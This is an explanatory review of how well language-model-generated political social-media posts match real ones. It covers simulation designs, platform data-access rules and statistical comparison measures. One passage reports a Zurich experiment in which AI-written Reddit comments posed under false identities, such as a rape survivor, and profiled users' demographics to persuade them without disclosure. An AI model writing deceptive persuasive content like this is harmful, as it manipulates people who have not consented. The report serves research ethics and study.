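# How closely posts written by language models match real political discussion on social media

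## What does it mean for synthetic posts to match a real public?

Researchers who study politics online now use language models, which are programs that generate text, to write social-media posts about elections, protests and crises. They treat these posts as a stand-in for what people said, or would say in a situation that has not happened. Synthetic posts are the ones a model writes for this purpose, and observed posts are the ones researchers collect from platforms such as X (formerly Twitter), Reddit and Bluesky. *The Algorithmic Caricature* (Gunjan, Benabderrahmane and Rahwan, 2026) uses "observed" rather than "human" because the collected posts may include bots, coordinated campaigns and text that people wrote with a machine's help.

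Whether synthetic posts match real ones depends on what a researcher compares. A single synthetic post can read exactly like a voter's, even if ten thousand of them together don't resemble the posts of any real public. Most of the evidence is about English-language posts on United States politics, and many of the models tested are older or smaller than those of late 2026.

### How a language model writes a post

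A language model writes a post one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Given the text so far, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, draws one, adds it to the text and repeats. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2022), in *Out of One, Many*, illustrate how the preceding text changes these probabilities. After "Can you come", the word "home" is likely and "bananas" is not, but changing "come" to "eat" makes "bananas" the more likely word. A prompt such as "You are a retired teacher from Ohio who votes Republican" also makes some continuations more likely and others less likely.

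The best-known setting for the draw is temperature. A temperature of T raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so that they sum to one. In an example from Barolo's *From Tokens To Agents* (2026), a guide for researchers, a model might continue "The study found that" with "participants" 8% of the time and "students" 3% of the time. At a temperature of 1, "participants" is 2.7 times as likely as "students". At 0.5 it is about seven times as likely, and at 2 only 1.6 times. A researcher who wants a thousand posts may run much the same prompt a thousand times, and a low temperature makes those posts more alike. Researchers cannot always control the temperature. Barolo notes that GPT-5 no longer accepts one, and OpenRouter's *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide* lists the same change for a 2026 model from Anthropic.

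The probabilities come from training. In pre-training, a model processes trillions of tokens, mostly from the web, and adjusts its parameters to predict each next token. The resulting base model only continues text, so it may treat an instruction as the opening of a document and continue it. To make an assistant, known as an instruction-tuned model, developers train the base model further on instructions paired with good responses, and then on people's rankings of competing responses. This extra training shifts the probabilities towards answers that raters prefer, and Barolo lists agreeableness and excessive caution among the side effects. The answers raters prefer from an assistant differ greatly from what people post on the night of a contested election, so there is reason to expect a mismatch before looking at any data.

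Researchers have several ways to steer a model towards writing like a particular group or person. A persona prompt describes the kind of person the model should write as. A few-shot prompt adds examples, usually a real user's earlier posts. Fine-tuning trains the model further on real posts, changing its parameters. Pagan, Törnberg and colleagues (2025) added these methods one at a time in *Computational Turing Test Reveals Systematic Differences Between Human and AI Language*. They began with a bare request for a reply, then added a persona description that GPT-4o had written from the user's past replies, then ten of those replies word for word, then related earlier posts retrieved by search, and finally fine-tuning.

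### Three ways to set up a simulation

In the simplest design, a researcher describes an event, such as the 2020 Black Lives Matter protests, and asks a language model for social-media posts about it. Gunjan and colleagues did this for nine events with ChatGPT versions 4 and 5.5 between March 2025 and May 2026. They compared 566,936 synthetic posts with 1,222,470 observed ones. Some of their prompts added a political role or stance, but none contained an observed post. Because no synthetic post in such a study has a real counterpart, researchers can only compare the two collections as a whole.

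A second design has the model write as a particular user. Nudo, Pandolfo and colleagues (2025), in *Generative Exaggeration in LLM Social Agents*, selected 1,186 people who had posted on X about the 2024 US presidential election and had models from the Gemini, Mistral and DeepSeek families answer tweets those people had replied to. In one condition the model received only a classifier's estimate of the user's political leaning. In the other it received the user's nickname, biography and a sample of past tweets. Cirulli, Cimini and Palermo (2025), in *How Large Language Models play humans in online conversations*, removed the last comment from Reddit threads from 2016 and had GPT-4 write a replacement, using the thread and the commenter's comments from the year before. This design pairs every synthetic post with a real one, so the two can be compared person by person as well as in total.

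The most ambitious design puts many simulated users on an artificial platform. In *From Caricature to Collective Artifact*, Michailidis, Törnberg and Santos (2026) ran most of their models with 500 users, whose personas they built from answers to the American National Election Studies, a long-running academic survey. If a respondent had rated a group at 10 or below on a 100-point scale, the persona said that the user hates the group; if the rating was 90 or above, it said that the user loves it. At each step, a simulated user reads ten posts and may repost one, share a news headline with a comment, or do nothing. After a repost, it can follow the author. *Using LLM Agents to Evaluate Prosocial Interventions on Social Media Platforms* (2026) describes 15,000 simulated users, running on GPT-4o-mini, who browse feeds of 40 tweets and can like, comment, repost or follow. These simulations produce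 networks as well as text, so researchers can also check whether the pattern of who follows whom looks real.

### Plausible, personal and aggregate success

These designs invite three different claims of success. A post may be plausible, meaning that a reader would accept it as something a person wrote. It may match what a given person wrote in the same situation. Or a whole collection may have the same distribution as the observed one in tone, length, stance or vocabulary, which is aggregate match. (How to measure the distance between two distributions is a subject of its own.)

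An invented example shows how much these can differ. Ten people post about a televised debate; six attack the candidate and four praise her. Suppose a model has read their earlier posts and estimates a 60% chance that each of them will attack her.

| How the synthetic posts arise | Would readers accept them? | Stances right, person by person | Share of attacks (observed: 60%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model writes each person's likeliest stance | Yes | 6 of 10 | 100% |
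| The model writes six attacks and four posts of praise, but gives the praise to people who attacked | Yes | 2 of 10 | 60% |
| A program shuffles the words inside each real post | No | No readable stance | No readable stance, though lengths and vocabulary match exactly |

Choosing the most likely stance for each person gives a better score for individuals but a worse one for the group. It tends to erase minority views, because a view that is always less likely than another never gets picked. A very low temperature has a related effect on word choice. Individual predictions would guarantee a match with the group only if they were all correct, and nobody expects a model to predict every post.

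Studies have found that generated posts can look real individually but differ from real posts as a group. Cirulli and colleagues found it hard to tell GPT-4's Reddit comments from real ones by looking at samples. But when GPT-4 impersonated real users, it wrote almost no comments against the community's own candidate, although 11.0% of the user histories in the pro-Clinton forum and 22.3% in the pro-Trump forum were classed as opposed. This result calls for some caution because GPT-4 also did the classifying, and the real comments that the team had removed were mostly neutral. *Simulating Online Social Media Conversations on Controversial Topics Using AI Agents* (Composta, Fontana and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar result for simulated users modelled on the 2022 Italian election. Their posts were coherent and their network was realistic, but tone and toxicity varied less than in the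 real data.

Plausibility and personal match can also conflict. Pagan and colleagues had models write 20 candidate replies to each message. They then picked the candidate closest in meaning to the real user's reply and, separately, the one a classifier was most likely to mistake for human writing. These were the same candidate in only about 5–10% of cases, compared with 5% by chance, so the two qualities were almost unrelated in this test.

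Plausibility is the easiest of the three to demonstrate and probably the least informative for social science. Taillandier, Zucker and colleagues (2026), in *From the Fluency Fallacy to the Micro-to-Macro Validity Gap*, argue that believable dialogue does not make a language model a valid model of human decisions. *Beyond pass or fail* (2026) points out that when a reader sees no difference between real and synthetic text, the two may really overlap, or the reader may have missed a difference.

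### Algorithmic fidelity, and why posts are harder than surveys

The idea that a model could stand in for a public took shape in survey research. Argyle and colleagues coined the term algorithmic fidelity for the degree to which the relationships among ideas, attitudes and social circumstances in a model mirror those in different human subgroups. Their assumption was that a model contains many distributions of answers and that the right prompt can select among them. They gave GPT-3 short first-person backstories drawn from real survey respondents ("I am a strong Republican", "I am white", and so on) and compared its answers with people's. Four criteria follow from the definition:

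- readers cannot distinguish the model's answers from human ones;
- readers can infer the backstory from the answer;
- the answer follows naturally from the backstory in form, tone and content;
- ideas, demographics and behaviour relate to one another as they do in human data.

The authors set no numerical thresholds and ask for repeated support across groups and datasets. They also state that fidelity does not imply that a model can simulate a specific individual. The concept therefore covers plausibility and part of aggregate match, but not personal match. *Framework-Based Qualitative Analysis of Free Responses of Large Language Models* (2023) extends it to free-text answers and explains that beliefs a researcher elicits from the model carry over to real people when fidelity is high but not when it is low.

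Fidelity within subgroups still does not give the right total, because the people whose writing fills the web are not a representative sample of anyone. Argyle and colleagues correct for this with a method they call silicon sampling. Write V for a vote and B for a backstory. The overall vote is then

P(V) = Σ P(V | B) × P(B),

the sum over all backstories of how people with that backstory vote, times how common the backstory is. The model supplies the first factor. The researcher takes the second from a nationally representative survey. How accurate simulated surveys turn out to be is a separate matter, but the logic is sound as long as the model gets each subgroup right.

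A standard for matching survey answers does not transfer directly to social media, because posts differ from survey answers in several ways. People post without being asked, whereas a survey makes respondents take a position on every question, as Michailidis and colleagues observe, and records where they stand but not necessarily how much they care. On a platform, people who don't care usually say nothing, and a simulation that requests a post from every persona removes that silence. Posts are also public, so people may be performing for friends, opponents or strangers in a way they would not on a confidential questionnaire. Many posts are replies, which make sense only next to the message they answer. And while each survey respondent fills in one questionnaire, one user may post hundreds of times and another may never post.

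### Posters, users and the electorate

That last difference is very large. Pew Research Center, a US polling organisation, found that 25% of adult American users wrote 97% of tweets between June and September 2021, according to The Star's *On Twitter, a minority of users are responsible for the majority* (2021). Political posting was also concentrated in an earlier Pew analysis, which Courthouse News reported, with 6% of users accounting for 73% of tweets about national politics. The Hill's *25 percent of adult Twitter users responsible for 97 percent of posts* also describes the most active quarter as more political than other users and less likely to see the civility of discussions as a major problem.

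An example based on the 2021 figures illustrates how this affects silicon sampling. Suppose that 70% of the most active quarter of users and 30% of the rest oppose a bill, and that within each group supporters and opponents post equally often. Opposition among users is then 0.25 × 70% + 0.75 × 30% = 40%, while opposition among posts is 0.97 × 70% + 0.03 × 30%, or about 69%. A simulation that wrote one post for each member of a representative sample of users would arrive at 40%, which is correct for users but about 29 percentage points too low for posts. To match the posts, the weight P(B) must be the share of posts written by people with a given backstory, which a survey of voters does not supply.

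The electorate is larger still than a platform's user base. Axios' *Only half of TikTok users actually post on the platform, report finds* (2024) gives Pew figures for TikTok in 2023. A third of US adults used it and about half of those posted, so roughly one adult in six posted. The quarter of users who posted most, about 8% of all adults, produced 98% of the public videos.

"Population" can mean at least four things here, as it may refer to eligible voters, a platform's users, the users who post, or the posts themselves. Gunjan and colleagues use "discourse population" to mean the posts, and aggregate match is a claim only about those posts. It also matters whom a benchmark represents. Michailidis and colleagues compare their simulated network with two real ones from Twitter, and warn that neither represents ordinary users. One consists of people who follow politicians and are probably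 stronger partisans than most, and the other consists of elected legislators. A simulation built from a national survey could match neither network and still be faithful to the survey.

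## Why do social scientists simulate political discussion instead of collecting it?

Until 2023, researchers could often download people's posts about an election. Twitter gave academics a free API (an interface that lets programs request data in bulk), and Meta ran CrowdTangle, a tool for following public posts on Facebook and Instagram. Twitter withdrew its free API in 2023 and Meta closed CrowdTangle in 2024, as Boutopoulou (2026) recounts in *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access*.

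Researchers simulate political discussion mainly because of this loss of data. Some would simulate it even if every archive were open, because they want to study feeds that don't exist yet or to avoid experimenting on people who haven't consented.

### The price of real posts, and the conditions attached

X now charges for each post instead of selling flat plans at $200 and $5,000, according to Duong (2026), *X replaces its $200 entry-level API plan with a pay-per-use model*. Reading a post costs half a cent on X's published price list, and X caps these plans at 3 million posts a month. At that price, a collection as large as Gunjan and colleagues' 1,222,470 observed posts would cost about $6,100. That is still an obstacle for a student, but probably not for a funded team.

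The conditions on using the data are harder to get around. X's *Developer Agreement* prohibits using X data to train any machine-learning model except Grok, the chatbot built into X. It also prohibits inferring users' political views or other sensitive attributes. Researchers who simulate particular users often want to do both, fine-tuning a model on real posts and estimating each user's political leaning from past tweets.

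Scraping, which means collecting pages automatically without the API, can expose researchers to financial liability. In November 2024 X added a clause to its terms that makes users liable for $15,000 if they break the terms by accessing more than a million posts in 24 hours. The Knight Institute (2024), a free-speech centre at Columbia University, warned that the clause would stifle independent research. ConductAtlas' *X Terms of Service*, a third-party summary of the version in force since 9 October 2026, still lists that sum for users outside the EU, the UK and the EFTA states.

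### Posts that have disappeared

Even well-funded researchers can't collect a post after its author or the platform has removed it, and political posts seem to disappear faster than others. For *Platforms' Research API Data Access*, Bekavac and Mayer (2026) ran a test account on TikTok in early 2025 that interacted mainly with election content. They recorded every post in its feed, then checked which ones were still online. By 4 March, 53.57% of the political posts remained, compared with 79.15% of the others. Some of the missing posts had reached more than a million plays. The gap of more than 25 percentage points is large, but one account can't establish a rate for all of TikTok.

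Researchers must also discard some posts they already hold. TikTok requires them to refresh their datasets at least every 30 days and delete whatever is no longer available. Under X's *Privacy and control are essential*, anyone who stores posts must likewise delete those that disappear from X.

These gaps affect both the reason for simulating and the benchmark used to judge the simulation. If moderators removed the most abusive posts about an election, the remaining posts are milder than what people read at the time. A simulation could then seem too hostile compared with the archive even if it closely matches the original discussion.

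### What European law has changed

The EU's Digital Services Act gives researchers a legal claim to platform data. Ohme and Seiling (2026), in *Finally, Access*, describe two routes under its Article 40. Article 40(12) covers publicly available data, while Article 40(4) lets vetted researchers request non-public data, such as logs of which posts users saw. Both routes are for research on "systemic risks", which include harm to elections and civic discourse, and apply to services that reach 45 million users in the EU. The Commission added Reddit to the covered platforms in August 2026, according to Peers (2026), in *Digital Services Act*.

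Platforms have been slow to give researchers the access the law requires, most visibly X. Alvarado Rincón, Ruf and Bering (2026) report in *How Researchers Won a Legal Fight to Access X's Data* that the European Commission found X accepted only 4.7% of researchers' requests. Their organisations challenged one of those refusals in court. Democracy Reporting International, a non-profit group, had asked for posts from the months around Hungary's 2026 election to look for coordinated fake accounts and foreign interference. In February 2026, a Berlin appeal court ordered X to provide the data without quota limits until 30 June.

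The European Commission had already fined X €120 million in December 2025, including €40 million for failures on researcher access. In July 2026 it accepted X's corrective plan. According to *Commission accepts X’s action plan to comply with Digital Services Act* (2026), X will give eligible researchers free access to public data and will stop prohibiting them by contract from scraping it. X has six months to do this, so in early December 2026 the deadline is still more than a month away. Bekavac and Palmieri (2026), in *What X's Corrected Action Under the DSA Fixes on Data Access*, point out that X has not promised to refrain from blocking scrapers by technical means.

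Researchers have been able to request non-public data since October 2025. Brandstätter (2026) reported in *First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review* that researchers had filed almost 50 requests by 20 May 2026, and that no researcher had yet received data.

The Act is less useful for research on United States politics. Bekavac and Mayer note that platforms have refused requests by arguing that a project did not exclusively concern systemic risks within the EU. The Commission rejected X's narrow reading of that term, according to Digital Watch's *EU decision regulates researcher access to data under the DSA*, but researchers studying American voters still have to show some connection to Europe.

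Approved researchers may also get incomplete data. Meta's research library once gave full access only to posts from accounts with at least 25,000 followers, which would have excluded 49.35% of the posts Bekavac and Mayer's test account saw on Instagram. Meta has since lowered the threshold to 100 followers, which would exclude 2.47% of them. Access is therefore better than it was two years ago, at least for some platforms and questions.

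### Posts that researchers cannot pass on

Researchers who collect posts often can't share them, so others can't check their results. Quoting even a public post can expose its author, because a reader can find the account by putting the quote into a search engine. X's *Restricted use cases* lets researchers share up to 50,000 full posts per recipient per day but not publish them. Many teams release only post identifiers, so other researchers must pay to download the posts again and can't get any that have since been removed.

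Synthetic posts may help researchers who can't get or share real ones. In *Leveraging GPT for the Generation of Multi-Platform Social Media Datasets for Research*, Tari, Khan and colleagues (2024) wanted to create datasets that any researcher could publish and reuse. They started with real posts about the 2022 US midterm elections from Twitter, Facebook and Reddit, along with posts by Dutch influencers. They showed GPT-3.5 three real posts at a time and asked for three new ones. Adriana Iamnitchi, who co-wrote that paper, has also had trouble getting access to real data. In *If at first you don't succeed*, Goanta and Iamnitchi (2026) describe how their Article 40 request was turned down.

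Synthetic text doesn't automatically protect privacy. With an early version of the prompt, GPT-3.5 often reproduced the real examples it was given, and the researchers had to reword the instructions to get new posts. Low temperatures caused much the same problem. A researcher would have to search a synthetic dataset for copied passages before releasing it.

### Experiments on feeds and on people

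Archives record what people did under the feed they had, not what would have happened under a different one, and usually only the platform can change the feed. Törnberg, Valeeva and colleagues (2023), in *Simulating Social Media Using Large Language Models*, add that even a large randomised trial mostly measures effects on individual users and misses what happens when those users post differently and other people respond.

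They instead built three artificial platforms, each with the same 500 simulated users running on GPT-3.5. The first showed users the most liked and commented posts from accounts they followed. The second ranked everyone's posts the same way. The third used what they call a bridging algorithm, which ranked posts by likes from the opposing party. They wrote that they aimed to explore possible outcomes of different feed designs, not to recreate real conversations. That aim requires less accuracy, but still some. If simulated Republicans react to Democrats differently than real Republicans do, the simulation could make the wrong feed look best.

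Researchers can also experiment on a live forum without the platform's help, but the people they study may not know about it. Between November 2024 and March 2025, a team from the University of Zurich had language models write more than a thousand comments on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people state an opinion and invite others to change it. The accounts' false identities included a rape survivor, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. For some comments, the team first had another model guess the age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics of the person being answered from that person's earlier posts. The forum bans undisclosed AI comments. Its moderators learned of the experiment only after it had ended, and told users in April 2025.

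The researchers replied that they had reviewed every comment before posting it, and that a realistic test of persuasion needed people who didn't know about the test. The university said its ethics committee had advised them beforehand to inform participants as far as possible and to follow the forum's rules, but that this advice was not binding. Reddit's chief legal officer called the experiment "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level". The university issued the lead researcher a formal warning, and the team decided not to publish.

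The Zurich team could have avoided deceiving anyone by using a simulation, but they wanted to know whether machine-written arguments change people's minds, and a simulated user saying it has changed its mind is weak evidence that a real person would. The moderators pointed out that OpenAI had tested its models' persuasiveness using an archived copy of posts from the same forum. That method doesn't require experimenting on people without their knowledge, but it does require access to the real posts.

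### Training detectors and rehearsing campaigns

Synthetic posts can also help train programs that detect machine-written campaigns. These programs learn from examples whose origin is known, which synthetic posts provide. On a real platform, nobody can be sure which posts a machine wrote. Tari, Šereiva and colleagues (2025), in *Towards High-Fidelity Synthetic Multi-platform Social Media Datasets via Large Language Models*, list training algorithms and testing tools among the intended uses of their data.

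Synthetic examples have had mixed results in detecting toxic posts. They improved detection in one earlier project, but a test on six toxicity datasets found no consistent gain. For detecting propaganda campaigns, synthetic posts should resemble what a propagandist's model would write, so it may matter little if they don't closely match what the public writes. The detector still needs real posts for comparison, and it may miss operators who disguise their text better than the researchers did.

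Political campaigns have begun to test messages on simulated voters. In *Here Come the Synthetic Voters*, Karpas (2026) interviews Claudio Novelli of Yale's Digital Ethics Lab, whose team wrote guidelines for this practice. The team advises against using simulated focus groups to learn how voters feel or make sense of politics. Whether simulation is suitable for testing a message depends on the stakes and on how closely it matches real voters. Novelli accepts using simulations for internal brainstorming but not for deciding whether to enter an alliance. One reason he gives is that models reproduce average behaviour well but outliers badly, and outliers can shift other people's opinions.

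Jennifer Stromer-Galley of Syracuse University raises a different worry in the same programme. Politicians help set the public agenda, so if they get their idea of public opinion from a model and repeat it to voters, the artificial opinion may become part of real public opinion.

### Can researchers validate a simulation without the data it replaces?

One objection to simulating posts when real ones are missing is that researchers need real posts to show that the simulation is accurate. In a 2024 study of synthetic datasets, for example, Tari and colleagues already had the kind of dataset they hoped to replace, so they could put real posts into every prompt and then compare the output with 1,000 real posts per platform.

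The usual reply is that validation takes far less data than a full study, so a small or old sample may be enough. Sampling theory partly supports this. A random sample of 1,000 posts, which costs $5 at X's current price, can estimate a 50% share to within about 3 percentage points, whether the full collection holds a hundred thousand posts or a hundred million.

The reply assumes that the sample is random, which is doubtful when political posts disappear faster than others and platforms decide which accounts to include. If the sample is random, the researcher can measure tone, length and stance from it directly and hardly needs the simulation for them. A small sample is less useful for measuring rare views. If 1% of posts express a view, a sample of 1,000 will contain about ten examples, and a researcher who found ten could plausibly put the true share anywhere from 0.5% to 1.8%. But that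 is also too few examples to show that a simulation gets the view right. The reply works better when the simulation supplies something the sample can't, such as text that researchers are allowed to publish.

Researchers who check a model against an old sample of posts assume that its errors stay the same over time. A model that matched posts about the 2020 election might not match those about 2028, since the issues, the slang and the platform's users will have changed, and the developer may have replaced the model. Old posts may also be in the model's training data, so a good match could come from memorization. A related problem is that the training data may cover events after the day being simulated. Törnberg and colleagues tried to avoid this by simulating a day that, by their account, fell just after GPT-3.5's training data ended. A fair test needs posts from after the model was trained,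 but researchers struggle to get such recent data.

No sample of posts, old or new, exists for a feed that no platform has used. The nearest test is to simulate a change that a platform did make and compare the results with what happened. Even if they match, the researcher must still assume that the simulation would be as accurate for a change nobody has tried.

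## How can two collections of posts be compared?

A researcher can compare observed posts about an event with a model's posts about the same event by scoring every post for qualities such as sentiment and length, then measuring how much the two sets of scores differ. The choice of measure matters because two collections can have the same average score and still be easy to tell apart.

### Collecting, cleaning and scoring posts

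Gunjan and colleagues begin their eight-step protocol by choosing an event, a range of dates and a list of search terms, such as hashtags, slogans and politicians' names. These choices can affect the result. Their observed posts about the US-Iran war came from YouTube, while those about every other event came at least partly from Twitter, so an apparent effect of the war could be an effect of the platform. Search terms can also create a difference in vocabulary, because every post found by keyword contains the keyword, while a model may discuss the same event without using it. One remedy is to apply the same keyword filter to the synthetic posts.

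Both collections then need identical cleaning. Stripping links and hashtags only from the observed posts, for example, shortens them and distorts any comparison of length. Duplicates are harder to handle because deleting them hides both real repetition, such as 5,000 people posting the same slogan, and a model's failure to vary its posts. Gunjan and colleagues found that removing duplicates typically changed the gaps in sentiment and toxicity between their collections by less than 0.005. Because the collections differed in size, they also compared 1,500 observed with 1,500 synthetic posts per event, which left the gaps unchanged.

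They measure sentiment with VADER, a program that looks up words in a dictionary of ratings, adjusts for features such as negation, and scores each post from −1 (most negative) to +1 (most positive). They measure toxicity with toxic-bert, a trained classifier that gives scores from 0 to 1, and length by word count. To find distinctive vocabulary, they rank words and two-word phrases by TF-IDF, which is high for terms that are common in one set of texts and rare elsewhere.

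Stance is harder to score automatically. Wang, Anbudurai and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Polarize Ideologically but Moderate Affectively in Online Political Discourse*, used speeches from the 2021 Congressional Record to find phrases that Republicans use more often, such as "gas prices", and phrases that Democrats use more often, such as "gun violence". They used these phrases to place each Reddit comment on a scale from −1 (liberal) to +1 (conservative). The score estimates a comment's general leaning. To learn whether a post supports a particular bill, a researcher needs a classifier trained on that question or people to read the posts. To compare topics, a program can group posts with similar content and calculate the share of each collection in each group.

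### Differences in average and spread

The simplest comparison is the mean gap, the absolute difference between the two averages:

Δ = |μ_syn − μ_obs|

Gunjan and colleagues call this the Caricature Gap. It is in the units of the score, so a gap of 0.2 in sentiment and a gap of 0.2 in toxicity aren't comparable. Cohen's d gets around this by dividing the difference by the pooled standard deviation:

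d = (μ_syn − μ_obs) / s, where s² = (σ²_syn + σ²_obs) / 2 for collections of equal size.

Researchers can use the variance ratio, σ²_syn / σ²_obs, to compare how varied the two collections are. It is below 1 when the synthetic posts are less spread out than the observed ones. Neither of the previous two numbers measures this variation.

An invented example with only three possible sentiment scores shows why the spread matters.

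| Sentiment score | Observed posts | Synthetic posts |
|---|---|---|
| −0.6 | 40% | 10% |
| 0 | 20% | 80% |
| +0.6 | 40% | 10% |

Both averages are 0, so the mean gap and Cohen's d are also 0. The observed variance is 0.8 × 0.6² = 0.288 and the synthetic variance is 0.2 × 0.6² = 0.072, so the ratio of synthetic to observed variance is 0.25. A researcher who compared only the averages would find no difference, even though most observed posts are clearly positive or negative and most synthetic posts are neutral.

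A small d can also be misleading in real data. Gunjan and colleagues report a d of only −0.23 for length across all events, although the standard deviation for synthetic posts was about a fifth of that for observed posts. A few very long posts can inflate a standard deviation, so the median and interquartile range are worth reporting as well.

### Distances between whole distributions

Two collections can have the same average and variance and still differ, for instance if one has a few extreme posts and the other has many moderately strong ones. Researchers can therefore compare the full distributions. P(x) is the share of observed posts with score x, and Q(x) is the share of synthetic posts with that score.

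Total variation is half the sum of the absolute differences:

TV = ½ Σ |P(x) − Q(x)|

In the example, the total variation is ½ × (0.3 + 0.6 + 0.3) = 0.6, so 60% of the synthetic posts would need different scores to reproduce the observed shares. Total variation runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no overlap. It doesn't depend on how far apart the scores are, so replacing neutral posts with mildly annoyed ones counts as much as replacing them with furious ones.

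Wasserstein distance takes into account how far apart the scores are. It is the smallest average distance the synthetic scores would have to move to match the real distribution. Here, 30% of the synthetic posts have to move from 0 to −0.6 and another 30% from 0 to +0.6, so the distance is 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36. If the three possible scores were −0.1, 0 and +0.1, total variation would still be 0.6, but the Wasserstein distance would fall to 0.06.

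A third family of measures comes from information theory. Kullback-Leibler divergence compares the two shares at each score as a ratio:

D(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) log₂ [P(x) / Q(x)]

*Evaluating Online Moderation Via LLM-Powered Counterfactual Simulations* (2025) uses it to choose among prompts, favouring the one whose simulated toxicity scores come closest to those in a real dataset. This measure has two awkward properties. It generally changes when the two collections swap places, and it is infinite if observed posts have a score that no synthetic post has. Jensen-Shannon divergence avoids both problems by comparing each collection with their average, M = (P + Q) / 2:

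JS = ½ D(P‖M) + ½ D(Q‖M)

In the example, M is 25%, 50% and 25%. D(P‖M) = 0.8 log₂ 1.6 + 0.2 log₂ 0.4 ≈ 0.28, and D(Q‖M) is the same, so the divergence is about 0.28 bits. This is the average amount of information that a post's score gives about which collection it came from. At one bit, the score would always identify the collection. Some software reports the square root (0.53 here) or uses natural logarithms (0.19), so published values are comparable only if they use the same definition.

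### What a detector can reveal

Total variation also limits how well anyone can tell the two collections apart. Suppose a detector receives only the sentiment scores of 100 observed and 100 synthetic posts from the example. Its best strategy is to label posts that score 0 as synthetic and all others as observed. This correctly labels 80 of the observed posts and 80 of the synthetic posts, for an accuracy of 80%.

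The general result follows from the same strategy. At each score the detector picks the collection with the larger share, so its accuracy on balanced data is ½ Σ max(P(x), Q(x)). The larger of two numbers is half their sum plus half their absolute difference. Adding this up over all scores gives 1 + TV, and so

best possible accuracy = (1 + TV) / 2 = (1 + 0.6) / 2 = 80%.

A detector that uses the full text may be more accurate, because wording and punctuation can reveal more than sentiment. By the same formula, if a detector labels 90% of new posts correctly, the total variation between the two collections of texts must be at least 2 × 0.9 − 1 = 0.8, apart from sampling error. Low accuracy is much weaker evidence that the collections are similar, since the detector may be a poor one. *Next Reply Prediction X Dataset* (2026) reports that detectors found persistent linguistic signatures in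 generated replies on X, particularly in those produced by prompting.

A classifier's high accuracy doesn't show how two collections differ, and it may come from something trivial, such as length. *Synthetic Longitudinal Case Notes for Human Services* (2026) checks for this with a method that also applies to social-media posts. A classifier separated real from synthetic notes with an AUC of about 0.96, meaning that, given a random note of each kind, it would rate the synthetic one as more likely to be synthetic about 96% of the time. When the researchers resampled the real notes to have the same spread of word counts as the synthetic ones, the AUC did not change, so length did not explain the result.

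### Vocabulary and meaning

Comparing vocabularies is tricky when collections differ in size, because the ratio of distinct words to total words falls as a collection grows. A vocabulary-growth curve avoids this problem. It plots the number of distinct words, v(n), against the total number of words read so far, n. *LLM-Generated Natural Language Meets Scaling Laws* (2024) describes the usual shape of the curve, known as Heaps' law:

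v(n) ∝ n^β

The exponent β is normally below 1, because later texts mostly repeat words from earlier ones. *Human–LLM Collaboration Is Transforming Complexity Metrics in Scientific Texts* (2026) reports an exponent of 0.539 for human text and 0.522 for GPT-3.5 text in one collection of answers to questions. If both curves had the same constant of proportionality, the human text would have about 26% more distinct words after a million words. Usernames and misspellings count as distinct words, so part of any difference may depend on how the researchers cleaned the posts.

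To compare meaning, researchers use an embedding model, which converts each post into a long list of numbers so that posts with similar content get similar lists. They then calculate the cosine similarity of two posts, which is 1 when the lists point in the same direction and near 0 when they are unrelated. Tari and colleagues did this for every pair of one real and one synthetic post. However, averaging over all pairs has the same weakness as the mean gap. If the lists are scaled to equal length, the result depends only on each collection's average list, not on how much its posts vary.

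In *Assessing Capabilities of Large Language Models in Social Media Analytics*, Davoudi, Thakkar and colleagues (2026) also look for the closest match in each direction. An invented example with two synthetic and three observed posts shows how the directions differ.

| Cosine similarity | Observed post 1 | Observed post 2 | Observed post 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic post A | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
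| Synthetic post B | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.1 |

The two synthetic posts have similarity scores of 0.9 and 0.8 with their closest observed posts, averaging 0.85. The three observed posts score 0.9, 0.4 and 0.2 with their closest synthetic posts, averaging 0.5. Each synthetic post resembles something a person wrote, but the model wrote nothing like the third observed post and only a weak match for the second. Davoudi and colleagues also calculate the share of observed posts that are the closest match for at least one synthetic post, which is one in three here.

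A related method draws a neighbourhood around each post, just large enough to reach its k-th nearest neighbour in the same collection. *SOL* (2026) defines precision as the share of synthetic texts that fall inside at least one observed text's neighbourhood, and recall as the share of observed texts that fall inside at least one synthetic text's neighbourhood. Coverage is the share of observed neighbourhoods that contain at least one synthetic text. A model that writes only typical posts can have high precision but low recall. The choice of k affects the results. In one comparison of two text generators in *SOL*, the better generator's lead in coverage shrank from 1.9 to 0.25 percentage points when k was 10.

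### Statistical significance and the need for a floor

A significance test is used to judge whether two collections could plausibly have come from the same distribution. With enough posts, the result is nearly always significant. For example, with 100,000 posts on each side and a standard deviation of 0.5, a sentiment gap of 0.005 (a Cohen's d of 0.01) is significant at the usual 5% level. If both sets of scores followed bell curves of equal width, the best detector using only those scores would identify a post's source correctly 50.2% of the time. Gunjan and colleagues found that virtually all their comparisons were significant and emphasised effect sizes, confidence intervals and dispersion instead.

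Tests can also miss real differences. In the three-score example, a test of the averages would usually find no difference, however many posts the researcher collected, because the averages are equal. Most standard tests also assume that posts are independent. When one user writes hundreds of them, the true uncertainty is larger than the test indicates. Resampling whole users rather than single posts corrects for this.

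To judge whether a distance is large, a researcher needs to know how far apart two sets of observed posts would be. Part of that distance is due to chance. Two random samples of 100 posts from the observed distribution in the example would have a total variation of about 0.08 on average, compared with about 0.008 for two samples of 10,000. Having more categories also increases the distance expected by chance. If the scores fell evenly into 20 bins instead of three, two samples of 100 would differ by about 0.25.

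*Synthetic Longitudinal Case Notes for Human Services* shows how much a baseline can change the interpretation of a score. When the researchers compared real notes with other real notes, precision was only 0.81. The synthetic notes scored 0.69, or 86% of that attainable level. Without the baseline, 0.69 would seem to suggest that almost a third of the synthetic notes were unrealistic. The serious failure was in the range of notes the model produced, with recall of 0.14 for the synthetic notes and 0.80 for the real ones. A second embedding model gave the same pattern, with synthetic precision at 98% of the real level and recall at 26%.

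For social media, one natural baseline is the difference between two random halves of the observed posts, with all of a user's posts kept in the same half. Another is the difference between two weeks of the same discussion, or between two platforms. If synthetic posts are as close to a sample from X as another sample from X would be, they match that platform. If they are only as close as posts from Reddit are, the model's errors are no larger than the differences between real groups of users, but the model still hasn't reproduced X.

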